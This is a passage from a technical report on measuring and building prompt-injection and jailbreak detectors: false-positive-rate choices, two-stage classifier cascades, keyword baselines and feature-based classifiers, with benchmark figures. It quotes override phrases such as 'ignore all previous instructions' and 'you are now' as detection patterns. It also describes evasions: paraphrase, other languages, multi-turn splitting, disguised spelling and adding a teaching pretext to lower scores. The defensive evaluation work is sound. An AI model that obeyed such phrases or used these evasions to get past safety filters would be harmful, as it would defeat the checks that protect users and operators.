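Liu cites PromptShield for this practice and uses an FPR of 1%. This rate separates current detectors well: the TPRs of Liu's fifteen detectors on AgentDojo ranged from 0.5% to 82.2%. Azov and colleagues set a stricter limit of 0.1%.

Other papers from 2026 use looser rates. Akinrele and Gowda report results at 1%, 5% and 10%, and *Defusing Explosive Prompts* prefers the TPR at 5% when a single number is needed. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) use 10% as a reference point for benign prompts chosen to resemble attacks. They call this rate permissive and say it would be too high for many applications. There is no common standard, so "low FPR" can mean different rates in different papers.

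*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's detectors for jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For a month from December 2025, the researchers ran the latest version in a shadow deployment, scoring real queries to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 model without affecting users. It flagged 0.05% of the queries. Anthropic had reported 0.38% for the first generation.

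Anthropic's summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, describes the 0.05% figure as the refusal rate on harmless queries. The paper defines it as the share of all queries that were flagged, so some of the flags may have been correct. The false-positive rate could therefore be lower than 0.05%, but it can't be noticeably higher if nearly all the traffic is benign.

The 87% drop in refusals claimed in the summary is relative to the 0.38% rate. In Cunningham and colleagues' comparison, their implementation of the previous generation has a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and two intermediate designs have rates of 0.038% and 0.036%. The final system refuses slightly more often than those two, but it needs much less computation, and human testers found fewer serious vulnerabilities in it per attempt.

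A false-positive rate of 0.05% is probably easier to achieve when detecting weapons content than when detecting prompt attacks in general. Few ordinary conversations involve weapons, whereas phrases like "ignore the above" and "pretend you are" occur in plenty of harmless ones. The rate shows what one provider was willing to accept with real users, and not every detector should be expected to meet it.

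### What 90% and 95% are good for

An operator who blocked every flagged conversation at a 95% true-negative rate (TNR) would turn away one in twenty harmless conversations. Hardly any operator would accept that, let alone the one in ten turned away at a 90% TNR. It still makes sense to compare detectors at these rates.

The choice of false-positive rate (FPR) depends partly on the size of the benign set. An FPR of 1% allows only two false positives among 200 benign conversations, and five among the 585 benign outputs in Liu's larger AgentDojo set.

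Another reason to allow more false alarms is that weak detectors can catch nothing at a very low FPR. At an FPR of 0.1%, both versions of ProtectAI caught none of the injections in the PromptShield benchmark, so they would look equally bad in a comparison at that rate. At 1%, the first version caught 7.0% and the second 2.0%. A keyword count may have no usable threshold at an FPR below 1%. Testing whether a classifier improves on keywords requires a rate at which the keywords detect some attacks.

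The benign set may also be much harder than ordinary traffic. Shire and Kim collected 872 prompts about security and similar subjects from public sources and tested three detectors that they had trained themselves. Among thresholds that kept the F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) at 0.95 or higher on the main test set, the lowest FPRs on the security prompts averaged between 23% and 28%. An FPR of 10% is a demanding target on such a set. The same threshold might produce far fewer false alarms on ordinary chat, where such prompts are presumably uncommon.

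False-positive rates of 5% or 10% are still too high for blocking. Comparing two detectors at these rates measures how well their scores separate attacks from benign prompts, but a paper that reports no results at lower rates has not shown that its detector is ready to block users.

### A cheap check before a costly one

Some detectors run at false-positive rates of 5% or 10%, because a flag only sends the conversation to a second detector that uses more compute. Anthropic cites this as an advantage of its two-stage design, since the first stage can have more false positives when it doesn't refuse requests itself.

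In the earlier example, 1,000 of the million conversations are attacks. A first stage with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10% sends 900 attacks and 99,900 benign conversations to the second stage, about a tenth of the traffic. In this example, the second stage flags 90% of the attacks and 1% of the benign conversations it receives.

| | Attacks | Benign | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 1,000 | 999,000 | |
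| Flagged by the first stage | 900 | 99,900 | 0.9% |
| Flagged by both stages | 810 | 999 | 45% |

The combined detector catches 81% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If the first stage uses 1 unit of compute per conversation and the second uses 20, running the second stage on everything would use 20 units per conversation. The combined detector runs it on only 10.08% of conversations, so it uses an average of 1 + 0.1008 × 20, or about 3 units.

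The example's result depends on the assumption that the second stage flags 1% of the benign conversations it receives. The first stage has already flagged these conversations by mistake, so they are probably harder to classify than average. If the second stage flagged 5% of them, there would be 4,995 false alarms and precision would fall to 14%. An evaluator should therefore measure the second stage on the conversations that the first stage passes on. Multiplying two false-positive rates measured separately on ordinary traffic will usually underestimate the combined rate.

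It helps if the two stages make different mistakes. In Cunningham and colleagues' system, the first stage is a probe that reads Claude's internal activations, and the second is a separate language model. On jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores agreed less closely with the language model's than the scores of two separate language models did with each other. The final score is a weighted average of the two stages' scores.

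Their first stage passed on about 5.5% of the traffic, down from about 10% in an earlier version. Nearly all of the traffic was presumably benign, so the two versions had TNRs of roughly 94.5% and 90%. Fewer than 1% of the queries that the later version passed on were eventually flagged.

Attacks that the first stage misses never reach the second, and in the example 100 attacks are lost this way. The first stage's TPR at a 90% or 95% TNR therefore limits what the whole system can detect, which makes it the right number for choosing a first stage. For the earlier version of its system, Anthropic's team began with the detection rate and set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks.

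### Why the order can change between 10% and 1%

If one detector gives very high scores to a few benign conversations, its ROC curve can cross another detector's between these rates, as the curves of A and B crossed at a higher rate. Suppose a test set has 1,000 benign conversations, of which 20 are about computer security. Detector C scores those 20 higher than nearly any attack but is otherwise very good. Detector D gives them low scores but misses some families of attacks.

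| | TPR at 10% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Detector C | 85% | 5% |
| Detector D | 70% | 60% |

At an FPR of 10%, C is allowed 100 false positives, so it can flag all 20 security conversations and still catch most attacks. At 1% it is allowed only 10, so its threshold has to be higher than the scores of almost all the attacks.

Akinrele and Gowda saw something similar on their test set of benign prompts that resemble injections. Models that had ranked well elsewhere lost much of their lead, and some caught almost no attacks at the lowest false-positive rates. Shire and Kim compared two fine-tuned language models, DeBERTa and DistilBERT. DeBERTa had a slightly larger area under the precision–recall curve, which covers all thresholds (0.9985 against 0.9979). But DistilBERT scored higher on the part of the ROC curve below an FPR of 10% (0.937 against 0.850).

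The order can change again at lower false-positive rates. In the PromptShield results, InjecGuard has a higher TPR than PromptGuard at a 1% false-positive rate, a lower one at 0.1% and a higher one again at 0.05%, although the 0.05% result rests on at most a dozen false positives. A lead at a 10% or 5% false-positive rate is therefore weak evidence about the order at 1%. An evaluator with a few thousand benign conversations should also report the TPR at 1%.

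### A rule for choosing the rate

The operator should first decide what happens to a flagged conversation. If the flag only writes a log entry or triggers an inexpensive automatic check, a false-positive rate of 5% or 10% can be reasonable, limited by the cost of storage or the second check.

If people review the flags, their capacity sets the limit:

highest FPR = (flags they can review − attacks among the flags) / benign conversations

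Suppose a service has 100,000 conversations a day, of which 100 are attacks, and its reviewers can handle 260 flags a day. A detector with a TPR of 60% produces 60 true flags, which leaves room for 200 false ones among the 99,900 benign conversations, so the FPR can be at most about 0.2%. The detector's TPR at that FPR may not be 60%, so the operator may have to repeat the calculation once or twice with the measured value. In this example, about one flag in four would be a real attack. If Axelsson was right about how people respond to false alarms, the operator may want an even lower FPR to keep reviewers attentive.

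Blocking calls for a comparison of costs. Shire and Kim point out that a blocked input never reaches the model at all, and Liu counts an agent's whole task as lost after one false flag. Let k be the number of false alarms that would do as much harm as one missed attack. Lowering the threshold is then worthwhile as long as

extra TPR / extra FPR > (1 − b) / (b × k)

The invented detector from the beginning of the report had TPRs of 60%, 80% and 92% at FPRs of 1%, 5% and 15%. Raising the FPR from 1% to 5% adds 20 points of TPR for 4 points of FPR, a ratio of 5. Raising it from 5% to 15% adds 12 points of TPR for 10 points of FPR, a ratio of 1.2. With one attack in 1,000 and k at 500, the right-hand side is about 2, which is between the two ratios, so 5% is the best of the three rates. With k at 100, the right-hand side is about 10, which is higher than both ratios, so the operator should stay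 at 1%.

Few operators could estimate k confidently, but they can calculate how large it would have to be to justify a given false-positive rate. For this detector, choosing 5% over 1% makes sense only if a missed attack is at least 200 times as harmful as blocking a harmless conversation. That might be true for an agent that can send money, but it seems unlikely for a chatbot that recommends recipes, where most successful attacks would do little damage.

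When capacity and cost both limit the false-positive rate, the operator should use the lower limit and compare the detectors at that rate, even if papers usually report results at a different one. If the benign set is too small to measure that rate, the operator can start by logging flags or sending them to a second check, and collect more benign conversations before blocking anyone.

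## Building a keyword baseline and seeing why it fails

Beating a list of ten phrases written in an afternoon is weak evidence that a classifier is good. In a fair comparison, the author of the keyword list gets the same development conversations that the classifier learns from, a similar amount of time, and the same rule for setting the threshold. Even with a careful list, some attacks contain none of the listed phrases, and some harmless conversations contain many of them.

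### Writing the patterns

The program should match patterns against a cleaned copy of each message and send the original on to the model. Cleaning converts the text to lower case, reduces each run of spaces and line breaks to one space, and removes invisible characters. NFKC Unicode normalisation replaces full-width letters and similar variants with ordinary ones. It doesn't change Cyrillic or Greek letters that look like Latin ones, so these need a separate replacement table.

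A reasonable list starts with three groups of patterns.

| Group | What a pattern matches | A harmless message that also matches |
|---|---|---|
| Override phrases | "ignore", "disregard" or "forget", followed within three words by "instructions" or "rules" | "Ignore my earlier instructions and use metric units." |
| Role reassignment | "you are now", "act as" or "pretend to be" | "Act as a job interviewer and ask me questions." |
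| Imitation of system messages | A line that begins with a label such as "System:" | A pasted log file with the same label |

Cleaning removes the capitals, line breaks and markup that patterns for imitated system messages match, so those patterns need a second copy of the text that keeps these features. The rule list that Shire and Kim wrote for their benchmark also has patterns for requests to reveal the system prompt and for encoded text.

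Each pattern should match a phrase rather than a single word, because a word such as "instructions" also occurs in recipes, manuals and homework. Allowing a few other words between the words of the phrase lets one pattern cover many wordings.

Word frequencies can suggest new candidates. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, ranked the words in a collection of attacks and in a collection of benign prompts, with the most frequent word first, and compared the two ranks:

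rank difference = rank among benign prompts − rank among attacks

A word that ranks 40th among attacks and 3,000th among benign prompts has a rank difference of 2,960, which makes it worth checking. Li and Liu used this difference to find words that cause false alarms, but the same words are natural candidates for a keyword list.

The author can choose weights by hand or derive them from the development conversations:

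weight = ln(share of attacks with a match / share of benign conversations with a match)

A pattern that matches 20% of attacks and 0.5% of benign conversations gets a weight of ln 40, or about 3.7. One that matches 30% of attacks and 10% of benign conversations gets ln 3, or about 1.1, although it occurs in more attacks. Adding half a match to each count avoids dividing by zero. Adding up weights treats matches as independent, but phrases from one group often occur together, so counting each group once per message is safer. Weighted sums also produce fewer ties than plain counts. If a program fits all the weights jointly, the list is a logistic regression on keyword features, and the evaluator should report it as one.

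### Combining matches over a conversation

Averaging scores over messages does not account for persistence. If four messages each score 0.5, any weighted average of them is 0.5, and it is still 0.5 for twenty such messages. A plain sum increases with repeated attempts, but it also increases over long harmless conversations, because they collect matches too.

Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, offers a compromise for a firewall that has to decide without running a language model:

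conversation score = highest message score + 0.45 × share of messages with a match + 0.15 × (number of different groups matched − 1) + bonuses

A message's score is the sum of the weights of the keyword groups it matches, capped at 1, or zero if nothing matches. Role reassignment has a weight of 0.5, phrases that plant an instruction for later have 0.4, and claims of authority ("admin said it was ok") and questions that probe for a way around the rules have 0.3 each. The firewall blocks a request when the conversation score reaches 0.7.

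Suppose a conversation has four messages that score 0, 0.3, 0 and 0.5, with matches from two groups. The conversation scores 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.875, and the firewall blocks it. A conversation whose four messages all match role reassignment scores 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95. A conversation with a single match of weight 0.3 in four messages scores about 0.41 and passes.

One bonus adds 0.2 when message scores have risen over at least the last three turns. Another adds 0.7 when at least three consecutive pairs of user messages are nearly the same, a sign that someone is retrying an attack. By the formula, the second bonus alone reaches the threshold, so the firewall could block someone who pastes four slightly edited drafts of the same letter.

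The author has to freeze the patterns, weights, cleaning steps and formula before testing. Adding even one phrase after reading the missed attacks in the test set turns that set into development data.

### Attacks that contain nothing on the list

A keyword score is zero for every conversation without a match, whether or not it is an attack. The highest detection rate the list can reach without flagging every conversation is therefore the share of attacks with at least one match. Attackers can avoid a match by paraphrasing, writing in another language, or spreading a request over several messages that each look ordinary.

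How much this matters depends on the attacks in the test. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested an open-source baseline of 26 pattern-based detectors on a range of public datasets, with its other detectors switched off.

| Test set | Attacks flagged | Benign items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LLMail-Inject (attacks on an email assistant) | 978 of 1,000 (97.8%) | none in the set |
| InjecAgent (injections in tool outputs) | 1,796 of 2,108 (85.2%) | none in the set |
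| Open-Prompt-Injection (five attack templates) | 128 of 200 (64.0%) | 0 of 8 |
| Garak (probes from a vulnerability scanner) | 3,294 of 5,968 (55.2%) | none in the set |
| AgentDojo (tasks for AI agents) | 17 of 35 (48.6%) | 11 of 97 (11.3%) |
| AgentHarm (harmful and harmless agent tasks) | 44 of 176 (25.0%) | 56 of 176 (31.8%) |
| deepset (mixed prompts) | 1 of 60 (1.7%) | 0 of 56 |
| NotInject (harmless sentences with attack-like words) | none in the set | 3 of 339 (0.9%) |

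The patterns caught nearly everything in LLMail-Inject, which consists mostly of the direct override phrases they target, and almost nothing in the deepset data, which is mostly paraphrases. AgentHarm is a poor test of injection detection because its harmful tasks need not contain an injection. Its harmless tasks are still useful for measuring false positives, and the baseline flagged a larger share of them than of the harmful tasks.

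Munirathinam also sorted the results for Open-Prompt-Injection, InjecAgent and Garak by attack type. Detection averaged about 92% for explicit overrides and 99% for data extraction attempts, but only about 37% for subtle indirect injections, in which the planted instruction reads like a legitimate request. A keyword list's published detection rate therefore means little without a description of how the test attacks were worded.

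Some attacks contain no text for a pattern to match. Corll's formula caught none of the attacks in two further datasets, one in which users steer the conversation towards harmful content step by step and one based on social engineering. Corll excluded both datasets from the main results because detecting these attacks requires a model that follows the meaning of the conversation.

### What happens when the list gets broader

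The obvious remedy is to add synonyms. Munirathinam tested a detector that compares each message with 187 stored attack phrases, using a method biologists developed to find similar stretches in two sequences. An identical word adds 3 points, a listed synonym adds 2, and a mismatch or an inserted word subtracts 1. An exact copy of a four-word phrase therefore scores 12, and a version with every word replaced by a listed synonym still scores 8.

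Adding this detector to the patterns raised the number of attacks caught in the deepset data from 1 to 14 of 60, with no false positives among the 56 benign prompts. On NotInject, false positives rose from 3 to 13 of 339, partly because requests to show instructions for something harmless, such as a chemistry demonstration, resemble attempts to extract a system prompt. On AgentDojo, adding the detector caught one more attack and flagged three more benign tasks.

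Whether the broader list is better depends on the false-positive rate the operator allows. Its FPR on NotInject is 3.8%, which meets a 95% TNR target. At this threshold it misses a 99% TNR target, which the original patterns meet.

### How harmless matches cost detections

Keyword matches in benign text cause false positives, and when the evaluator fixes the true-negative rate (TNR), these matches also reduce the number of attacks caught.

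In the invented keyword count earlier in this report, 24 of the 200 benign conversations had at least one hit. Reaching a 95% TNR therefore meant raising the threshold to two hits, which cut the detection rate from 60% to 25%.

Suppose that 14 of those 24 benign conversations and 5 of the attacks match only the pattern "act as". Without this pattern, 55 attacks and 10 benign conversations still have a hit, and those 10 are exactly 5% of the benign total. The evaluator can now flag every conversation with a hit and catch 55% of the attacks at a 95% TNR. This is more than double the previous detection rate, even though the deleted pattern occurs in real attacks.

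Giving "act as" a low weight has the same effect at this threshold, and the pattern still adds to the score when other patterns match too. Either way, the rule author should make such changes using the development conversations. For each pattern, it is useful to count separately the attacks and the benign conversations that only that pattern flags.

### Security questions in public chat data

Harmless matches are most common in conversations about security. A lawyer might ask why it would be risky for a research tool to obey "disregard your system prompt", and a keyword rule for that phrase would match the question. Shire and Kim give a similar example, which their simplest learned model scored as a probable injection.

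Words that the model had weighted heavily as signs of an attack also appeared in benign prompts. Of 872 benign prompts from public sources, 198 (22.7%) contained override terms such as "disregard", "directives" and "instructions", and 342 (39.2%) contained terms that refer to systems, tools or context.

A 90% TNR on this set allows 87 false positives. A detector that flags every prompt containing an override term produces 198, for a TNR of 77.3%. Flagging system, tool or context terms instead gives a TNR of 60.8%. Flagging both groups gives a TNR between 38% and 61%, depending on how many prompts contain terms from both. To reach 90%, the detector has to require more than one hit, so it misses every attack that contains only one of these words.

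Shire and Kim selected these prompts by topic, which accounts for some of the overlap in vocabulary. The rates are still useful for calculating how many such prompts a service can receive before it uses up its false-positive allowance. The table assumes that no other benign prompt contains a listed word, which favors the keyword rules.

| Words on the list | Share of security-related prompts with a match | Share of benign traffic that uses up a 5% FPR | Share that uses up a 10% FPR |
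|---|---|---|---|
| Override terms | 22.7% | 22% | 44% |
| System, tool and context terms | 39.2% | 13% | 26% |

A tutoring service for schoolchildren is unlikely to reach any of these shares, whereas an assistant for software developers might easily exceed 13%.

Single words like "instructions" make an unusually bad list, and phrases should do better. Shire and Kim's rule list uses phrases and regular expressions, and it flagged none of the benign prompts in their main test set. But it caught only 3.5% of the attacks there, and it flagged 337 (22.9%) of the 1,472 prompts in their full set of difficult benign prompts, including 600 written to resemble attacks. The list has no weights and flags a prompt on any match, so its threshold can't be made stricter. Shire and Kim meant it as a lower bound, and a weighted list with more patterns would probably do better.

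The next table compares it with four learned detectors at their default thresholds.

| Detector | Attacks caught, main test set | Difficult benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Rule list | 3.5% | 22.9% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 85.8% | 21.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 36.9% | 15.2% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 42.0% | 18.0% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 94.4% | 80.4% |

Three of the learned detectors caught many more attacks than the rule list while flagging fewer of the difficult benign prompts. Training on examples doesn't guarantee this improvement, since DeBERTa-PI didn't achieve it. The false-positive rate also depends on the mix of benign prompts. ProtectAI v2 flagged 41.0% of the 600 written prompts but only 8.3% of the 872 from public sources.

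Shire and Kim retrained one of their detectors, DeBERTa, with 419 additional benign examples written to resemble attacks. At a fixed threshold, its FPR fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on the 600 written prompts, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the public ones. Exceptions added to a keyword list for imagined false alarms may likewise do little to prevent the ones that real users cause, so it is better to collect false alarms from logged conversations.

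### Attack words in everyday sentences

Li and Liu built NotInject to test whether detectors react to single words. They started with words that ranked much higher among attacks than among benign prompts. GPT-4o-mini removed words unrelated to attacks, and three people with security expertise scored the rest. That left 113 trigger words, including "ignore".

GPT-4o-mini then wrote harmless sentences containing trigger words, 113 each with one, two and three. Their subjects ranged from daily life to programming, and some were in other languages. The model checked the sentences for possible injections, and people also reviewed them. Li and Liu's paper illustrates the problem with a question about whether it is safe to ignore a warning in some code.

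All 339 sentences in NotInject are benign, so the accuracy Li and Liu report is the true-negative rate. The four open-source detectors they tested in 2024 all scored below 60%, so each wrongly flagged more than 40% of the sentences. Li and Liu compare these scores with the 50% expected from random guessing. A detector that flags nothing would score 100%, so a good score on NotInject means little without a detection rate.

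Munirathinam's patterns flagged only 0.9% of the same sentences. They require a phrase such as an override command, so a sentence that merely contains "ignore" doesn't match. On this kind of benign text, a well-written keyword list can have far fewer false positives than a learned detector that overweights individual words. The same strictness is probably much of the reason these patterns caught only 1 of 60 attacks in the deepset data.

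In *CAPTURE*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) put NotInject's trigger words in harmless requests to six kinds of assistant, including travel, shopping and Python coding assistants. They tested InjecGuard, which Li and Liu had trained to avoid flagging harmless text because of such words. InjecGuard correctly passed about 87% of the harmless prompts in NotInject itself, but for five of the six assistants it flagged at least 98% of the harmless requests and missed at least 98% of the attacks. For the Python assistant, it flagged under 1% of the harmless requests and missed about 36% of the attacks.

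GPT-4o, prompted to act as a detector, flagged between 3% and 13% of the harmless requests and missed between 7% and 16% of the attacks. It had also generated the test data, which may have helped it. These models are now old, but dependence on conspicuous phrases still appears in newer research. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) showed several safety classifiers variants of a request about credit card details, a little at a time. The phrase "credit card details" had the most influence on the verdict, and moving it within the request could reverse the decision. The illustration used three prompts and concerned harmful content, not injections.

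### A keyword score that caught 90.8% of attacks

Corll's results, measured on whole conversations, are much better than those of the other keyword lists. The formula caught 534 of 588 attack conversations (a TPR of 90.8%) and flagged 121 of 10,066 benign ones (an FPR of 1.20%).

The false-positive rate is the more convincing of the two numbers. The benign conversations include 10,000 real exchanges with ChatGPT from a public collection called WildChat, each with at least three user messages. All 121 false positives came from these exchanges. The false positives include role-play ("you are now in character as"), questions about what an AI model can do, and stories with authority figures. Corll kept only conversations in which no message was marked as toxic. This may have removed some role-play that the patterns would have flagged, so the rate on unfiltered traffic could be higher.

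The 54 attacks were missed because of how the formula calculates scores. Of these, 39 matched only a group with a weight of 0.3. Such a conversation reaches 0.7 only if at least 89% of its messages match, so in a conversation of eight or fewer messages, all of them must match. For example, three matches in four messages give 0.3 + 0.45 × 0.75, or about 0.64. The other 15 attacks opened with harmless messages, which lowered the share of matching messages.

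None of these explanations involves an attack that matches nothing on the list, probably because of how Corll built the test set. Nine attacks were handwritten. Corll assembled the other 579 from sentences in WildJailbreak, a public dataset of adversarial prompts, using sentences that matched four of the detector's own pattern groups. About 82,000 prompts yielded 5,529 different sentences, so many prompts probably contained nothing suitable, though repeated sentences make it hard to know how many. The 90.8% is therefore a detection rate for attacks phrased in ways the list was designed to recognise.

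It is also unclear whether Corll tuned the formula on the same conversations used in the final test. According to the paper, tuning used a separate validation set, and the final results come from a held-out 20% of the data. Yet the chart of the tuning runs is labelled with the same 588 attacks and 10,066 benign conversations, and at the chosen setting it shows the same TPR and FPR as the final test. The TPR depends heavily on the setting. Raising the persistence factor from 0.375 to 0.4 increased the TPR from 77.4% to 89.8%, because a conversation in which every message matches a group of weight 0.3 then scores exactly 0.7. The FPR rose only from 1.11% to 1.19%.

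The result also depends on the labels. Sixty of the benign conversations contain one injection among three or four harmless messages. Corll labelled them benign to check that an isolated phrase would not trigger a block, and the formula flagged none of them. Counting them as attacks would lower the TPR to 534 / 648, or 82%. The full firewall also checks single messages against a separate set of patterns, but Corll switched that check off for this test.

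Precision in the test was 81.5%, with attacks making up 5.5% of the conversations. If one conversation in 1,000 were an attack, the precision formula would give

0.908 × 0.001 / (0.908 × 0.001 + 0.0120 × 0.999) ≈ 7%

or about 13 false flags for every true one. Corll takes the 81.5% as evidence that the patterns are specific enough for production. At a precision of 7%, that is reasonable if a flag triggers a log entry or a second check, but hard to defend if the firewall blocks the user.

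### When a keyword list is good enough

An operator can check whether a single match should be enough to raise a flag by running the frozen list over a few thousand logged conversations that are known or presumed to be benign. If the share with a match is below the allowed false-positive rate, one match is enough, and the detection rate equals the share of attacks that contain a match. If the share is higher, the operator has to remove patterns, lower their weights, or raise the threshold and miss attacks with few matches.

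Estimating the share of attacks that the keyword rules match is harder. Collections of known attacks often overrepresent familiar phrases, especially if someone found the attacks by pattern matching. An operator should therefore also test the rules on paraphrased attacks, attacks in the languages that users write in, and indirect injections without override phrases, and report the detection rate for each kind separately.

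A keyword list is often enough against attacks that people copy from one another. Once a wording is circulating, an operator can add a pattern for it the same day, without collecting training data. Corll's formula takes microseconds per request, so it also suits services where running a model on every message is impractical. A list alone is too weak for an assistant that reads email or web pages and can act on what it finds, because Munirathinam's patterns missed about 63% of subtle indirect injections.

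## Building a classifier from several kinds of features

A multi-feature classifier can combine keyword matches with evidence that a keyword list can't provide, such as how close a message is in meaning to known attacks.

### What each kind of feature can see

Word frequencies are the simplest features. The usual version is TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which gives each word in a message the value

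TF-IDF = occurrences in the message × ln(training messages / training messages that contain the word)

Suppose that 9,500 of 10,000 training messages contain "the" and 50 contain "disregard". Each occurrence of "disregard" then has a value of ln 200, or about 5.3, and each occurrence of "the" has a value of only about 0.05. A high value means that a word is rare, and a harmless word such as "rhubarb" could also have one, so the classifier has to learn from the labels which rare words point to attacks. Akinrele and Gowda use up to 20,000 single words and pairs of neighbouring words, so "previous instructions" can have its own value.

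A word-frequency classifier ignores any word that did not occur in its training data. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained such classifiers on jailbreaks from four sources and tested them on jailbreaks from five others. The classifiers classified 72% of the unfamiliar attacks as benign with high confidence. Some of their classifiers also count short runs of characters, which helps against disguised spelling. If an attacker writes "instructi0ns" with a zero, the whole word no longer matches, but seven of its ten three-character runs still do.

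A keyword flag is a yes-or-no feature that equals 1 if the message matches a group of patterns. An existing keyword list can supply the patterns unchanged, and the classifier learns a weight for each group.

Sentence embeddings represent a message's meaning as a few hundred numbers, which a language model computes so that messages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The classifier can use these numbers directly or use one number derived from them, the similarity to the closest known attack. It can then treat "Set aside what they told you earlier" as suspicious even if the message matches no listed phrase. But embeddings capture a text's subject as well as its intent, so a lesson about prompt injection will usually be closer to real injections than a recipe is.

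Further training can make embeddings better suited to the task. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (Qiu and Li, 2026) trains the embedding model to place harmful inputs near each other and away from benign ones. On four test sets, this raised the accuracy of a distance-based detector by 9 to 18 percentage points.

Structural signals describe the form of a text. Majhi's team uses eight: length in characters, length in words, average word length, the shares of punctuation, capitals, digits and special characters, and the amount of word repetition. They can reveal an encoded passage or a block of capitals, but help little with a short, polite attack.

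Conversation-level features include the number of turns, the total length, and the similarity between consecutive user messages, which can reveal retries. Turn count needs care in a synthetic dataset, where it may separate the classes only because of how the conversations were generated.

Features can also be ratings that a person would understand. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction*, studied medical students' messages to simulated patients. Six people rated each message for professionalism, medical relevance, ethical behaviour and distraction from the task. The researchers trained language models to predict these ratings, and a classifier used the four predictions as its features.

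### A structural score worked through

Akinrele and Gowda designed the Instruction Boundary Violation Score to detect text presented as having more authority than its source has. The score adds a fixed weight for each kind of evidence its rules find.

| Evidence | Weight |
|---|---|
| Overriding earlier instructions, rules or safeguards | 3.6 |
| Imitating a system, developer, assistant or tool label | 3.1 |
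| Encoding, disguised text or filter evasion | 2.8 |
| Risky use of tools, such as running hidden commands | 1.8 |
| Role reassignment | 1.2 |
| A harmful subject, such as malware or weapons | 0.9 |
| Step-by-step phrasing | 0.4 |

Step-by-step phrasing counts only alongside stronger evidence, since recipes use it too.

Interaction terms add points when suspicious signs occur together. For example, evasion combined with an override adds 2.0, and evasion combined with a harmful subject adds 2.2. The prompt that told the model to drop its instructions and encode a secret word therefore scores 3.6 + 2.8 + 2.0 = 8.4.

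Combining an override with an imitated label adds 2.4 to the score, with another 2.6 if the two are within 140 characters of each other and 1.0 because the combination is so specific. With these weights, a message that begins "System: ignore all previous instructions" scores 3.6 + 3.1 + 2.4 + 2.6 + 1.0 = 12.7, and almost half of that comes from the combination.

The score also drops by 1.2 for a research, homework or defensive context, by 1.0 for a discussion of system prompts or jailbreak detection, and by 0.4 or 0.6 for a long prompt. The first two deductions don't apply if the rules have found an override, evasion or a harmful subject, so an attacker can't lower the score of an override by adding "for my class". But a teacher's lesson that quotes "ignore all previous instructions" also gets the full 3.6 points, because the quotation matches the override rule.

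Small changes in wording can greatly change a prompt's score, as two of the published examples show. A prompt for a story about exploiting credit card systems "without getting caught" scored 6.5, because that phrase matched an evasion rule and triggered the extra points for combined evidence. A request for the next steps in a known computer exploit, including how to "hide evidence", scored only 0.9 because the evasion rules didn't match that wording.

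A classifier can use the total score as a single feature, or take the components separately and learn its own weights for them. Either way, a reviewer can see from the matching rules why a prompt received its score. The score also improved detection on some test sets but not others.

### Logistic regression with three features

With an intercept and invented weights for three features, the sum z and the score in a logistic regression are

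z = −3.0 + 1.5 × override phrase + 4.0 × similarity to known attacks − 2.0 × security-teaching context

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The first and third features are 1 if present and 0 if absent, and similarity runs from 0 to 1.

| Conversation | Override phrase | Similarity | Teaching context | z | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack with a familiar override phrase | 1 | 0.95 | 0 | 2.3 | 0.91 |
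| Paraphrased attack | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| The same paraphrase presented as a lesson | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | −1.4 | 0.20 |
| Benign lesson quoting an override phrase | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | −1.9 | 0.13 |
| Recipe question | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | −2.2 | 0.10 |

A keyword count scores the paraphrased attack 0 and the benign lesson 1, so any threshold low enough to catch the attack also flags the lesson. The classifier ranks the attack higher, scoring it 0.65 and the lesson 0.13.

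In the third row, an attacker exploits the teaching feature by adding a sentence about a security course, which lowers the score from 0.65 to 0.20. A threshold of 0.15 would still catch this attack and let both benign conversations through, but the operator can use it only if few other benign conversations score above it.

Each weight determines how much a feature changes the odds of an attack, which are the probability of an attack divided by the probability of a benign conversation. An override phrase multiplies the odds by e^1.5, or about 4.5, and a teaching context divides them by e^2, or about 7.4.

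A program finds the weights by minimising a total penalty over the training examples. The penalty is −ln(score) for an attack and −ln(1 − score) for a benign conversation. An attack that scores 0.65 adds 0.43 to the total, and one that scores 0.05 adds 3.0, so confident mistakes influence the weights most. Programs usually add a penalty for large weights as well, which keeps a feature that occurs in only a few examples from getting an extreme weight.

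The score is a realistic probability only if attacks are as common in the traffic as in the training data. If the invented classifier was trained on equal numbers of attacks and benign conversations, a score of 0.65 would correspond to a probability of about 0.2% in traffic where one conversation in 1,000 is an attack. Correcting for the base rate shifts z by the same amount for every conversation, so it doesn't change their ranking or the detection rate at a fixed FPR.

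### What boosted trees and fine-tuned encoders add

Logistic regression adds up a weighted contribution from each feature, so it can't learn that an override phrase matters only outside a teaching context unless someone supplies that combination as another feature. Boosted trees can find such combinations without that extra feature. They consist of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the previous trees' errors. This flexibility also makes them more likely to learn accidental patterns in a small training set.

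With a few informative features, boosted trees may do no better than logistic regression. Nguyen and colleagues gave several classifiers the same four predicted ratings and tested them on 281 messages, 61 of them jailbreak attempts. The published precision and recall imply that logistic regression and two kinds of boosted trees, XGBoost and LightGBM, each flagged 22 of the 220 benign messages. At this FPR of 10%, logistic regression caught 52 attempts, XGBoost 51 and LightGBM 49. The messages came from only eleven conversations, so these small differences are weak evidence, but they give no sign that boosted trees help.

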